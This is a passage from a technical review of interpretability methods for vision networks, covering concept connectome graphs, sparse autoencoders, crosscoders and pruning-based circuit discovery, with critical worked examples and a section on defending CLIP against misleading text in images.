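Vectors for the same concept can also be inconsistent between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports a case in which the concept "cross" appeared to favour a class in one layer and count against it in the next. The paper found no set of vectors that was fully consistent across the layers it examined, possibly because each layer represents a different component of the concept. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) treats the inconsistency as a defect and merges the vectors from all layers into one, which makes the scores steadier. But a cross-layer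 graph needs the separate vectors, because its edges are meant to explain how one layer's version of a concept gives rise to the next layer's.

### From image segments to concepts

The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC), which produced the "tow truck" graph, finds concepts without labels. It builds a graph for a class from 50 images of that class and the layers the user selects.

Kowal and colleagues begin by dividing each image into segments. At the highest selected layer, a clustering algorithm groups positions with similar activations. This might separate a truck from the road. At the next layer down, the algorithm divides each segment again using that layer's activations, so the truck might split into cab, crane and wheels. It chooses the number of segments by measuring how well separated they are.

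In ResNet-50, the average segment covered 4 per cent of the image in the first of four selected layers and 48 per cent in the last. ACE, an older method that segments the image by colour, produced segments of about 2 per cent for every layer. Kowal's group takes the growth as evidence that the segments follow the filters' receptive fields. But the method itself causes much of the growth, because each earlier segment lies inside a later one and can't be larger than it. The segments also grew from 10 to 54 per cent in a vision transformer, whose early layers can already draw on the whole image.

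The second step turns segments into concepts. Kowal's group sets everything outside a segment to zero, resizes the result and runs it through the network again, so that the surroundings can't influence the segment's activations. Averaging these activations over all positions gives one vector per segment. They then group the vectors from all 50 images with k-means, starting with 25 clusters per layer and discarding those that contain too few images. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept, and these concepts are the nodes of the graph.

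Averaging discards the spatial arrangement of features the layer detects separately. If a layer has one filter for wheels and one for windows, a segment with windows above wheels gets the same vector as one with wheels above windows.

### How a lower concept gets an edge to a higher one

For the edges, Kowal and colleagues adapted TCAV to work between two hidden layers. They train a linear classifier to separate the lower concept's segments from random images, which gives a concept activation vector $v_j$ in the lower layer $j$. The upper concept is a cluster centre, $q_l$, in layer $l$. For each segment $x$ that belongs to the upper concept, they calculate

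$$S(x) = \nabla \lVert f_l(f_j(x)) - q_l \rVert_2 \cdot v_j$$

Here $f_j(x)$ contains the lower layer's activations, and $f_l$ is the part of the network that turns these into the upper layer's activations. The expression between the double bars is the distance from the segment to the centre of the upper concept. The gradient describes how this distance changes with the lower activations. The edge weight is the fraction of segments with a positive sensitivity:

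$$e_{j \to l} = \frac{\text{number of segments with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of segments in the upper concept}}$$

Kowal and colleagues explain that $S$ should be positive when a step towards the lower concept brings the segment closer to the upper one. The printed formula gives the opposite sign, because the gradient of a distance points in the direction that increases the distance.

A small example confirms this. Suppose each layer has two filters and the upper layer copies the lower one. A segment has activations of (1, 1), the upper concept's centre is (4, 5), and the lower concept's vector is (0.6, 0.8). The distance to the centre is 5. A step of 0.1 along the vector, to (1.06, 1.08), reduces the distance to 4.9, so the lower concept helps. But its sensitivity is −1, because the gradient of the distance is (−0.6, −0.8).

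The formula needs a minus sign, or the fraction should count negative values. The original TCAV code does the latter. Its relevant function, quoted in a forum question titled *Gradient of activation arrays*, uses a gradient that points toward lower class probability and counts products below zero. The VCC pseudocode gives the gradient the same sign as the printed formula and uses a threshold of 1 instead of 0. These are probably misprints, but anyone who implemented the formula as printed would get one minus the intended weight for almost every edge.

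### What the fraction discards

With the sign corrected, suppose that five segments belong to the concept "wheel on the road" and that three lower concepts have these sensitivities:

| Lower concept | Sensitivity for each segment | Edge weight | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Asphalt | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.17 |
| Brown | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

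The weight measures how consistently a lower-layer concept has an effect in the right direction, regardless of the effect's size. Wheel and asphalt therefore get the same weight, although asphalt has almost no effect on four segments and a strongly negative effect on the fifth. Brown gets the highest weight because its effect is consistent, even though it is tiny.

Keeping the size as well as the sign would be easy. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, covers scores based on both. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) estimates the size of a concept's contribution to the class score with a generalisation of integrated gradients, which also helps with saturation.

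The weights are also easy to misread because 0.5 is the neutral value. A lower concept with no consistent effect would move about half the segments closer and the other half away. A weight of 0.1 therefore indicates consistent inhibition, but the diagrams draw it as a faint line, which suggests a weak connection. Kowal's group uses 0.5 as the neutral value in its significance test, which repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keeps only the edges that differ from 0.5. The average weight at the first of ResNet-50's four selected layers was 0.41, so many of the surviving edges there must be inhibitory, though Kowal's group describes the early concepts as weaker.

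The concept activation vectors could introduce another error. Each classifier separates segments on a black background from complete random photographs, so it could rely partly on the black areas. The vectors for wheels and asphalt would then share a component unrelated to either. Giving the random images similar black areas would remove this clue.

### Tests of the concepts and their connections

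To check that the concepts matter to the network, Kowal and colleagues suppressed them in images from 50 ImageNet classes. They picked one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted a multiple of its vector from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. In MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions.

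This shows that the concepts aren't arbitrary, but random directions are easy to outperform. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the cluster centres have no negative weights. Subtracting a cluster centre therefore reduces many responses at once, whereas subtracting a random direction usually raises about half of them. Subtracting a concept from an unrelated class would be a harder comparison.

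They tested the edges by following every path from a concept to the class score. For a concept with $P$ paths of $L$ edges each, the average path strength is

$$\text{APS} = \frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p}\sum_{l} e(l,p)$$

where $e(l,p)$ is the weight of edge $l$ on path $p$. They compared this with the sum of the class scores that the network gave to the concept's segments on their own. The two were positively correlated in VGG-16 and a vision transformer, and the supplementary material reports the same for four more models. This suggests that the code uses the intended sign, even if the printed formula doesn't.

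The test provides much weaker evidence about any particular edge. A path with weights of 1 and 0 has the same strength as one with two weights of 0.5, although the first may contain a link that works against the class. Adding up the class scores also favours concepts with many segments. And a correlation with the class score doesn't establish that the wheel concept helps to produce "wheel on the road". Testing that would require removing the wheel concept and measuring what happens to the later one.

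### From twenty concepts to two

Kowal's group used VCCs to compare how networks build their concepts. They drew graphs covering every layer of VGG-16, MobileNetV3 and MViT, a vision transformer, for ten ImageNet classes. The number of concepts peaked at around 20, 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background.

The segmentation accounts for at least some of this pattern. If the average segment in ResNet-50's last layer covers 48 per cent of an image, each image has about two segments, and 50 images supply only about 104 segments in which to look for concepts. The peak of 20 is also close to the limit of 25 clusters. The network may well distinguish more features in its last layer than VCC extracts under these settings.

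In the graph for "jay" in GoogLeNet, the last selected layer had separate concepts for blue jays, other jays and two kinds of background. The bird concepts drew on concepts for bird parts, branches and other scenery in the layer below, while the background concepts drew only on those for scenery, such as branches and green leaves.

The researchers also found that versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 trained on stylised images, or without class labels, had fewer low-level concepts than the standard versions. They suggest that both kinds of training make the network rely less on texture or colour. This is plausible, since stylising changes a photograph's textures and the label-free training varied its colours.

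Their conclusion that connections become stronger near the output is less secure. In ResNet-50, the average edge weight was 0.48 at the third selected layer and 0.92 at the fourth. But the researchers used the ordinary TCAV formula for edges from the fourth layer, which lead to the class score, so some of the increase could come from the change of formula.

### A tricycle mistaken for a rickshaw

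A VCC can help locate the source of a mistake. To examine why ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw, Kowal and colleagues built a graph for each class. They divided the photograph into segments and matched each one to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts. In the second through fourth selected layers, the background and the tricycle's collapsible hood were closer to rickshaw concepts.

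From this, the researchers cautiously suggest that the hood and background may have caused the mistake, which is a reasonable hypothesis. Distance to a concept doesn't measure influence on the output, so the next step would be to cover the hood and see whether the prediction changes. In a second example, the network classified a church as a vault. The door matched a church concept, but the cement frame around it matched vault concepts.

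A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while a graph of all layers takes 36 hours. At that rate, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about ten days with four layers and four years with all of them. The researchers have no method for choosing which layers to include, so a user who graphs only four could miss the layer where a mistake begins.

### Tracing concepts through a single image

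The Interlayer Concept Graph, which Kim and colleagues built for ResNet-50, explains one image at a time. It uses the same dictionary of concepts for every image but new edges for each one.

The dictionary was built from the activations at one position in each of 50,000 images, favouring positions that contributed to the class score. A form of k-means then produced eight times as many concepts as the layer has filters, or 16,384 for a layer with 2,048. A new image's activations at each position become a weighted sum of a few of these concepts, plus a remainder. The concepts that contribute most to the class score become the graph's nodes.

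For the edges, they measure how closely the upper layer's activations point in the direction of the target concept $v_t$:

$$S = \sum_i u_{it}\,\cos(\tilde{x}_i, v_t)$$

The vector $\tilde{x}_i$ contains the upper activations at position $i$, calculated from the lower layer's concepts, and $u_{it}$ is the strength of the target concept there. Integrated gradients then divides this score among the lower concepts. The resulting edge weights have both a size and a sign, unlike VCC's fraction.

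In a ReLU network without biases, the edge scores into a target concept would add up to zero, with the helpful concepts balancing the unhelpful ones, because the cosine ignores the length of a vector and fading in all the lower concepts together wouldn't change it. ResNet-50 has biases, so this isn't exactly true of it, but an edge still mainly describes how a lower concept turns the activations towards or away from the target, not how much of the target's strength it supplies.

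Kim's group tested the edges by removing lower-layer concepts in order of importance and measuring how far the upper-layer activations turned away from the target. On 100 images, integrated gradients identified the influential concepts better than the other attribution methods they tried. When they added concepts back, the match with the target sometimes rose above its original level and then fell back to it, because the last ones added were inhibitory.

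This is a more direct test than VCC's correlation, since it intervenes on one layer and measures the effect on another. But it starts from an approximation of the activations, whose relative error was between 0.37 and 0.69 in the eight blocks compared. At an error of 0.6, the part the approximation misses accounts for 36 per cent of the activations' squared length, and the graph can't attribute anything to it.

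For an image of a tiger cat that ResNet-50 classified as a boxer dog, the graph linked concepts for striped legs and faces in the lower half of the image to "tiger cat", and features in the upper half to "boxer". The researchers also altered a photograph of a border collie so that the network classified it as a sea slug. The graph linked the new class partly to a concept for black-and-white stripes, which had originally come from the dog's fur. These explanations are more specific than a heat map, though Kim's group chose the concept labels and presents the cases as qualitative examples.

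Some recent graphs still rely on correlation. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed list of concepts and estimates how relevant each one is to each filter in each image. If the relevance of "cornered shape" to one filter and the relevance of "digit 7" to a filter in the next layer rise and fall together across images, the method draws an edge from the first to the second. Like an edge in an explanatory graph, this edge shows only that two things occur together. Because the method takes the absolute value of the correlation, a concept that suppresses another can get the same edge as one that supports it. The networks studied had only three and five layers, and each distinguished two classes.

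### Sparse autoencoders as a source of nodes

K-means represents a group of similar activations by their average, which may contain several features that often occur together. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to separate the features. It approximates the activations $x$ at one position as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

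$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The penalty makes most strengths zero, so each position has only a few active features. The autoencoder can learn many more directions than the layer has filters, which is necessary if the layer stores features in superposition.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as filters. The autoencoder for mixed3b learned the missing curve detectors, as well as features that closely matched the known ones. Gorton tested both the new detectors and the matching features on drawn curves of different orientations and radii, as Cammarata's group had done with the filters, so the evidence for the new detectors doesn't depend only on someone's impression of example images.

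The autoencoders also split some polysemantic filters. Filter 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and Gorton found separate features for boundaries in general and boundaries with fur. Filter 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each orientation, plus a third feature that responded to both.

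Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty $\lambda$. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that a graph's nodes can depend on a training setting. Gorton describes the results as examples and doesn't claim to show how often the method works.

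Kim's group had less success with sparse autoencoders in ResNet-50. In the six earlier blocks they compared, the relative error was between 1.25 and 1.90, worse than the 1 that an all-zero approximation would score. This suggests a problem with the training or settings more than a general weakness of the method, particularly as the autoencoders beat k-means in the last two blocks. Still, the errors were a good reason for the group to choose k-means for their graph. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found that some autoencoder features in the final stage of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, were interpretable, but others still combined several meanings.

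### Linking sparse features across layers

A sparse autoencoder supplies nodes for one layer, but finding the edges between layers requires another method. Bozoukov used ablation in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. He trained autoencoders on layers mixed4a to mixed4e, keeping only the 32 strongest features at each position. To extend a circuit, he removed the activations most closely related to a feature, found the position in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature there with the most similar direction.

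The resulting circuit starts in mixed4b with features for left-facing and right-facing animals. Both lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to one feature for fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs in mixed4d. The circuit resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah's group traced through the filters, where left-facing and right-facing detectors also converge.

But it is weaker evidence because Bozoukov removed all the activations at a position, including those of any other features there. One of those other features could have caused the change in the next layer. Subtracting only the chosen feature's direction would isolate its effect. The study also gives only one example circuit, so it doesn't show how often such links occur.

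Research on language models offers a more systematic way to score these edges. To build an attribution graph, *CLT-Forge* (2026) freezes the network's non-linear operations at their state for one input, then measures how much a lower feature's direction contributes to the input of a higher feature. In a convolutional network with ReLUs, this would be activation times gradient, with features in place of filters. Work on vision models has so far focused mainly on transformers, as in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), and no full graph of sparse features through the layers of a convolutional network seems to have appeared.

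### Features spread over branches and layers

Even a node that covers every filter in one layer may be too small. Gorton first trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only one of the module's parallel branches, the one with 5 × 5 filters. Gorton reasoned that the network would probably compute each feature in the branch with the most suitable filter size.

Later experiments on the whole layer contradicted this. No feature lay entirely in the 5 × 5 branch. The most concentrated had about 80 per cent of its positive weights there, and many were spread across several branches. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the original results still hold. But an autoencoder trained on one branch would miss parts of other features, so Bozoukov trained his autoencoders on whole layers. He found that animal features in mixed4d typically had about 40 to 60 per cent of their weight in the 5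 × 5 branch.

Superposition can also occur across layers. In cross-layer superposition, a feature is spread over filters in two or more layers, so no direction in any single layer represents all of it. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, this could arise when a network has more layers than a calculation needs. The network may then do part of the calculation in one layer and part in the next, although the two parts function in parallel, much like the branches of an Inception module.

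The idea that a feature can be split across layers is most plausible in networks with skip connections. In ResNet-50, a later block receives the sum of what earlier blocks have added, so it can combine half of a feature from one block with half from the next. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so the later of the two layers would have to pass on the first half as well, and a direction in that layer could then represent the whole feature.

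Cross-layer superposition is hard to distinguish from a feature that one layer creates and later layers merely preserve or amplify because, as Shi and colleagues note, both could make a feature appear in many layers. Bozoukov mentions examples of cross-layer superposition in his conclusion, but his evidence is that neighbouring layers contain similar features connected by a circuit. He compares some of these features to copies, which suggests features that persist across layers at least as much as features divided between them.

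A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers together, can represent a feature that spans layers as a single node. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) applied a variant to the layer mixed3b that combines transformed versions of an image, such as rotations, instead of layers. The variant grouped curve detectors into one family and line detectors into another. Curve features returned to their original response only after a full turn, and line features after half a turn. Replacing each set of rotated detectors with one node could make a graph much smaller.

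Crosscoders trained across layers may not find features that span those layers. In transformers, *fmxcoders* reports that the weights of a typical feature were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers drove its activation. If the same happens in convolutional networks, a node that appears to span five layers may belong to only one.

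## Finding circuits by ablation and pruning

Olah's group picked the filters in InceptionV1's car circuit by hand, which is slow and doesn't show how much of the car detector's response those filters account for. Several newer methods select filters or connections automatically. Most then check the result by ablation, which means setting filters or connections to zero and measuring what changes.

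The methods start from example images of a concept, from the filters that respond unusually strongly to one image, or from a single filter or class whose response must be preserved while the rest of the network is pruned.

### Growing a circuit from example images

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) specify a concept with 25 to 100 images. For every pair of filters in neighbouring layers, they compute activation times gradient on each image and average the results. The user chooses $k$, the number of filters in each layer of the circuit.

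In the lowest layer, the search picks the $k$ filters with the highest total scores to the next layer. It then works upwards, picking the filters that receive the highest total scores from the filters already chosen. Finally, it sweeps down and up through the layers, rechoosing each layer's filters by their links to the chosen filters in adjacent layers, until the circuit stops changing.

For example, suppose $k$ is 1 and two layers have two filters each, with these scores:

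| | To filter C | To filter D |
|---|---|---|
| From filter A | 5 | 4 |
| From filter B | 1 | 7 |

Filter A has the higher total, 9 against 8, so the search starts with A and follows its strongest link to C. When the search goes back down from C, the strongest input is A again, so it stops there. It has missed the strongest link, from B to D. The search therefore doesn't always find the best circuit, though this is less likely to matter when $k$ is large.

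The group tried the method on InceptionV1 with 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, keeping five filters per layer. The search found the car detector in mixed4c and the three filters that Olah's group had linked to it, which detect windows, wheels and car bodies. It also found other filters that respond to cars in all three layers searched. This result is encouraging, although the car circuit is one of the clearest examples known.

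### Cutting the circuit out

Rajaram and colleagues test a circuit in two ways. In edge pruning, they set the circuit's filters in its first layer to zero and let this change affect only the circuit's filters in the second layer, while all other second-layer filters keep their original responses. In circuit pruning, they set the circuit's filters to zero in every layer and keep all other filters at their original responses.

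Circuit pruning is a weaker test of the edges than edge pruning, although it sounds more thorough. In the circuit's last layer, the chosen filters are set to zero and the others keep their original values, whatever happened in the lower layers. Unless some connection bypasses that layer, removing only its chosen filters would therefore give the same output. Edge pruning does test links, but only those between the first two layers.

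To get a network with known intermediate concepts, the group made a dataset called CatFish. Each image contains two small photographs from different ImageNet classes on a plain background, and the correct answer is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". There are ten classes and 20 pairs. The group retrained InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these images, then looked for the circuit for each concept using 25 images that showed it twice.

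Edge pruning lowered accuracy on the pairs that contained the concept. Choosing the most active filters instead had a much smaller effect, and choosing circuits at random or by the size of their weights had almost none. Accuracy on the other pairs rose slightly, because the network stopped giving the removed concept as a wrong answer.

The pruned network's mistakes are the best evidence that the circuits are specific. After the group pruned the sports car circuit, the network still recognised the loafer in a picture of a sports car and a loafer, but it divided its prediction about equally among the pairs that include a loafer. If the pruning had merely damaged the network, its mistakes would probably have been less orderly.

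However, CatFish makes the task unusually easy, because every class consists of two separate objects and training encourages the network to detect each one. In an ordinary photograph, a concept such as "wheel" may share many more filters with the things around it. The group also ran a similar test on the ordinary InceptionV1, replacing the car circuit's signals with those from a photograph in the "banana" class. This changed the predictions for sports cars more than doing the same to circuits chosen by weights, by attribution to the output or at random.

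### Stopping CLIP from reading

CLIP can misclassify an object that has a misleading label attached. For example, it may classify an apple as an iPod if the apple has a note saying "iPod" stuck to it. Rajaram's group built a small test of this weakness from photographs of red and green traffic lights, with text pasted on them that named the opposite colour. CLIP had to choose between "red traffic light" and "green traffic light".

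To find the filters that respond to text, the group pasted the same two phrases onto unrelated ImageNet photographs and ran the search on 50 images. Pruning the circuit removed 6 per cent of the edges in CLIP's third layer and raised its accuracy on the misleading traffic lights from 3 to 87 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the text must have determined the original network's answer almost every time.

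The change is large, but the test covers only two phrases, and the images used to find the circuit came from the same two. The group also chose among several layers and circuit sizes, and doesn't report how well the pruned network classified traffic lights without text. Because the defence uses circuit pruning, its success may depend only on the last filters in the text circuit.

Later defences have been tested more broadly, mainly on versions of CLIP that are vision transformers. They intervene on attention heads, the components that move information between image patches. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) ranks the heads by how much attention they pay to the part of an image that contains text, then switches them off one after another, skipping any whose removal doesn't help. This improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on images from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading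 text, and lowered it by less than one point on images from the same classes without it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) finds the heads without class labels and reports improvements of up to 46.9 per cent, with at most 1 per cent lost on ordinary images. These results support the idea that CLIP's ability to read text in images is concentrated in a small part of the network, but they identify only that part, not the connections leading to it.

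### Several circuits for one image

A search that starts from a set of images returns one circuit for what the images have in common. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) instead look for separate circuits for the different things in a single image. They begin with every filter whose response to the image is in the top 1 per cent of its responses across the dataset. Each of these root filters starts its own circuit, which grows forwards through the network.

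To extend a circuit, they set its current filter to zero and measure how much each filter in the next layer falls. If $a_i$ is the original response of next-layer filter $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ is its response after the change, the neuron sensitivity score is

$$S_{NS}(i) = \frac{\max(0,\ a_i - \hat{a}_i)}{\sum_j \max(0,\ a_j - \hat{a}_j)}$$

The second score, semantic flow, compares the images that activate the two filters most. With $T_{\text{source}}$ and $T_{\text{target}}$ as the two sets of top images, it is

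$$S_{SF} = \frac{|T_{\text{source}} \cap T_{\text{target}}|}{|T_{\text{source}}|}$$

An edge has to pass a threshold on each of the two scores. For sensitivity, Kwon's group uses peaks over threshold, a statistical method that models the highest scores separately and picks out the exceptionally large ones. They recommend starting from the 90th to 95th percentile. For semantic flow, the threshold is the average over all the filters in the next layer.

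Suppose the next layer has four filters, each filter has ten top images, and the thresholds are 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.15 for semantic flow:

| Next-layer filter | Change when the source is zero | Sensitivity | Top images shared | Semantic flow | Edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Q | −3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| R | −1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | No |
| S | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

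Filter S's activation rises when the source is removed, so the source was inhibiting it. The method discards inhibitory links by design. It also discards the link to filter Q, on the grounds that two filters with no top images in common are probably connected by accident.

That second rule risks deleting important edges. If the source detects windows, its top images may all show houses, while a car detector's top images all show cars. The rule would then delete the edge between them, even though windows could be an essential part of the car. The rule favours chains of filters that respond to variations on one theme, and some of the published examples fit this pattern. One circuit for a peacock in ResNet-50 goes from broad blue tones to blue scales and textured blue surfaces, then to blue patterns on decorative objects.

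The separate circuits do help to describe an image. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. The group also examined a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 had classified as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", and so did doubling the responses of a circuit related to the dog. Kowal's group had matched parts of the misclassified tricycle photograph to concepts. This test goes further because the group changed the network and measured the result.

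### How much the circuits matter

For 100 randomly selected ImageNet images, Kwon and colleagues removed the filters in the circuits and recorded the average logit, the network's raw class score. They compared this with removing the same number of filters at random, or only from outside the circuits:

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Outside filters removed | Random filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
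| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

In ResNet-50, removing the circuits lowered the score by 10.76, about ten times as much as removing filters outside them. So the circuits contain filters that matter to the prediction. But every circuit starts from a root filter that responds unusually strongly to the image, and many of the filters outside may hardly respond. A fairer comparison would remove equally active filters that belong to no circuit, or keep the root filters and remove only those the search added.

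A second experiment tested the edges in the last block of ResNet-50. Performance fell when Kwon's group removed the highest-scoring edges first, and rose when they added those edges back first. Rajaram's method gave slightly steeper curves, so it was somewhat better at picking out the connections that the prediction needs. Kwon's group replies that its own method separates the concepts instead of producing one circuit for all of them. The extra detail is a reasonable trade for slightly lower accuracy in this test.

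The group also surveyed 33 people, of whom 70 per cent agreed that the new circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome, and over 90 per cent found the connections appropriate. The circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for diversity. These answers don't show that the network uses the connections, especially since the semantic flow rule selects edges that look sensible.

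### When two filters act together

Sensitivity scores come from removing one filter at a time. With $N$ filters there are $2^N$ possible combinations to remove, far too many to try, so Kwon's group treats the single removals as an approximation. Two small examples show how it can fail. Filters $a$ and $b$ both have a response of 1, and $y$ is the response of a later filter:

| Later filter | Intact | Without $a$ | Without $b$ | Without both |
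|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either: $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both: $y = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, each filter is a backup for the other. Removing either has no effect, so neither gets an edge, although the response depends entirely on the pair. In the second row, each filter gets full credit for the response, so their effects add up to twice the total. Activation times gradient gives the same scores in both cases, so the search by Rajaram's group can also miss backups when it chooses filters. Its tests remove the chosen filters together, but this can't recover a pair of backups that the search left out.

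Removing connections one after another, without putting them back, handles backups better. *Seeing Through Circuits* applies this approach, originally developed for language models, to vision transformers. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a copy of the image with the object painted out. If the class score barely changes, the connection stays out while the search tests the next one. In the first row of the table, the search would remove $a$ with no effect and then have to keep $b$. The final circuit would work but include only one of the two backups, and which one would depend on the order of testing.

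### Pruning everything a filter doesn't need

Instead of building a circuit up, a search can start with the whole network and remove what a chosen filter doesn't need. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, remove individual kernels, the grids of weights between pairs of filters, so each removal deletes one edge from the graph. For a filter whose response to image $x$ is $f(x)$, they look for the pruned network $\bar{\theta}$ that minimises

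$$\sum_{x} \left| f(\theta; x) - f(\bar{\theta}; x) \right|$$

while keeping no more than a set number of kernels. $\theta$ stands for the original weights. The surviving weights keep their original values, because retraining them could create a circuit that wasn't in the network before.

Trying every combination of kernels is impossible, so the group ranks kernels with a score. The most successful score multiplies each value in a kernel's contribution map by its gradient and averages the absolute values of the products. This keeps strongly inhibitory kernels, unlike in Kwon's circuits. Two other scores use weights instead of activations, and one of these, FORCE, recalculates the scores in ten rounds as the network shrinks.

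Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 filters in each of five networks: AlexNet, a version of AlexNet trained to have many near-zero kernels, VGG-11, an Inception network and ResNet-18. They compared each filter's responses to 2,000 images before and after pruning. Pruning by any of the three scores preserved the responses better than keeping the largest weights did. FORCE partly accounts for how removals interact, but it did no better than the simpler scores. This suggests that interactions weren't a major obstacle here, although FORCE also makes approximations.

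The group then pruned circuits for all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version with many near-zero kernels, every filter's responses correlated above 0.99 with the originals when half of the relevant kernels remained. Results varied widely when a fifth or fewer remained. Some filters still worked with only 0.1 per cent of their kernels, but about 81 per cent of circuits that small had no unbroken path from the image to the filter.

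One third-layer filter needed just 13 of its 12,864 kernels, few enough to draw in full. The resulting circuit mostly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre, which is much simpler than the filter's feature visualisation suggested. The circuit's responses correlated closely with those of the original filter. However, correlation ignores changes in scale, so a circuit that responded half as strongly as the filter to every image would still get a perfect score, even though the layers above might treat the weaker responses quite differently.

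### Separating the meanings of one filter

Pruning can also test whether a polysemantic filter detects two different things or a feature they share. Hamblin's group studied a filter in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned one circuit to preserve the filter's response to the terriers and another to preserve its response to the metal.

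As the circuits got smaller, each lost its response to the other circuit's kind of image well before it lost its response to its own kind, which should not happen if a shared feature caused both responses. The two circuits used much the same kernels in the first layer but different ones after that. When the group repeated the experiment with two random mixtures of terrier and metal images, the circuits no longer separated. This control makes the result convincing, at least for this filter, and a second filter that responds to monkeys' faces and written text gave a similar result. PURE splits filters on the same principle but traces only one layer back, whereas these circuits extend back to the image.

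The same approach can divide a filter that appears to have a single meaning. A circle detector in the fourth layer responds to arcs in any orientation. A circuit pruned for one arc still responded to arcs of different sizes, but no longer to arcs in other orientations. Circuits for different orientations shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Other circuits inhibited the filter in response to corners, which may help it distinguish circles from squares.

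### Circuits for whole categories

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extend pruning from filters to AlexNet's 1,000 class scores. For each class, they rank the weights and remove the lowest-ranked until accuracy falls below a limit. To measure accuracy, they replace that class's score with the pruned circuit's and leave the other 999 scores unchanged. Accuracy is how often the network predicts the class correctly minus how often it predicts the class for images of other classes.

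The circuits averaged 47.5 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 52.3 per cent for the whole network, so they kept 90.9 per cent of its accuracy. Their average sparsity was 45.3 per cent. Andrade and Konkle don't specify whether this is the share of weights removed or kept (Hamblin's group uses "sparsity" for the share kept), but about half the weights remained either way.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) reports much smaller circuits, with a median of 5.0 per cent of connections being enough for 85 per cent of the original accuracy. Accuracy peaked at a median of 188 per cent of the original, with 13.3 per cent of connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes the interference. Alternatively,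 pruning may inflate the chosen class score, which would produce more correct answers but also more false alarms. The abstract doesn't mention a correction for false alarms.

A newer version of the method prunes positive and negative connections separately to preserve a circuit's balance between excitation and inhibition. It also sets how much to prune from each layer by measuring the loss in accuracy. With these changes, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, found circuits that used 6 per cent of the network for each class and were 2 per cent more accurate than the original.

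The circuits kept about 93 per cent of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2 per cent in the sixth, which is fully connected. Only about 2.5 million of AlexNet's roughly 61 million weights are in its convolutional layers, so these layers can still be too dense to draw even when a circuit keeps a small share of the weights overall. The classes also share much less of the network in the higher layers. In the sixth layer, the median connection belonged to only 3 of the 1,000 circuits.

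### Choosing where to start

The starting point and direction of a search affect what it can find:

| Method | Starts from | Direction | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Images of one concept | Up and down until the circuit stops changing | Inhibition; layers that need more or fewer than $k$ filters |
| Kwon and colleagues | Filters that respond strongly to one image | Forwards | Inhibition; parts whose top images differ from those of the whole |
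| Hamblin and colleagues | One filter and a set of images | Gradients go backwards from the filter, then pruning removes kernels in all layers below | What the network later does with the filter's response |
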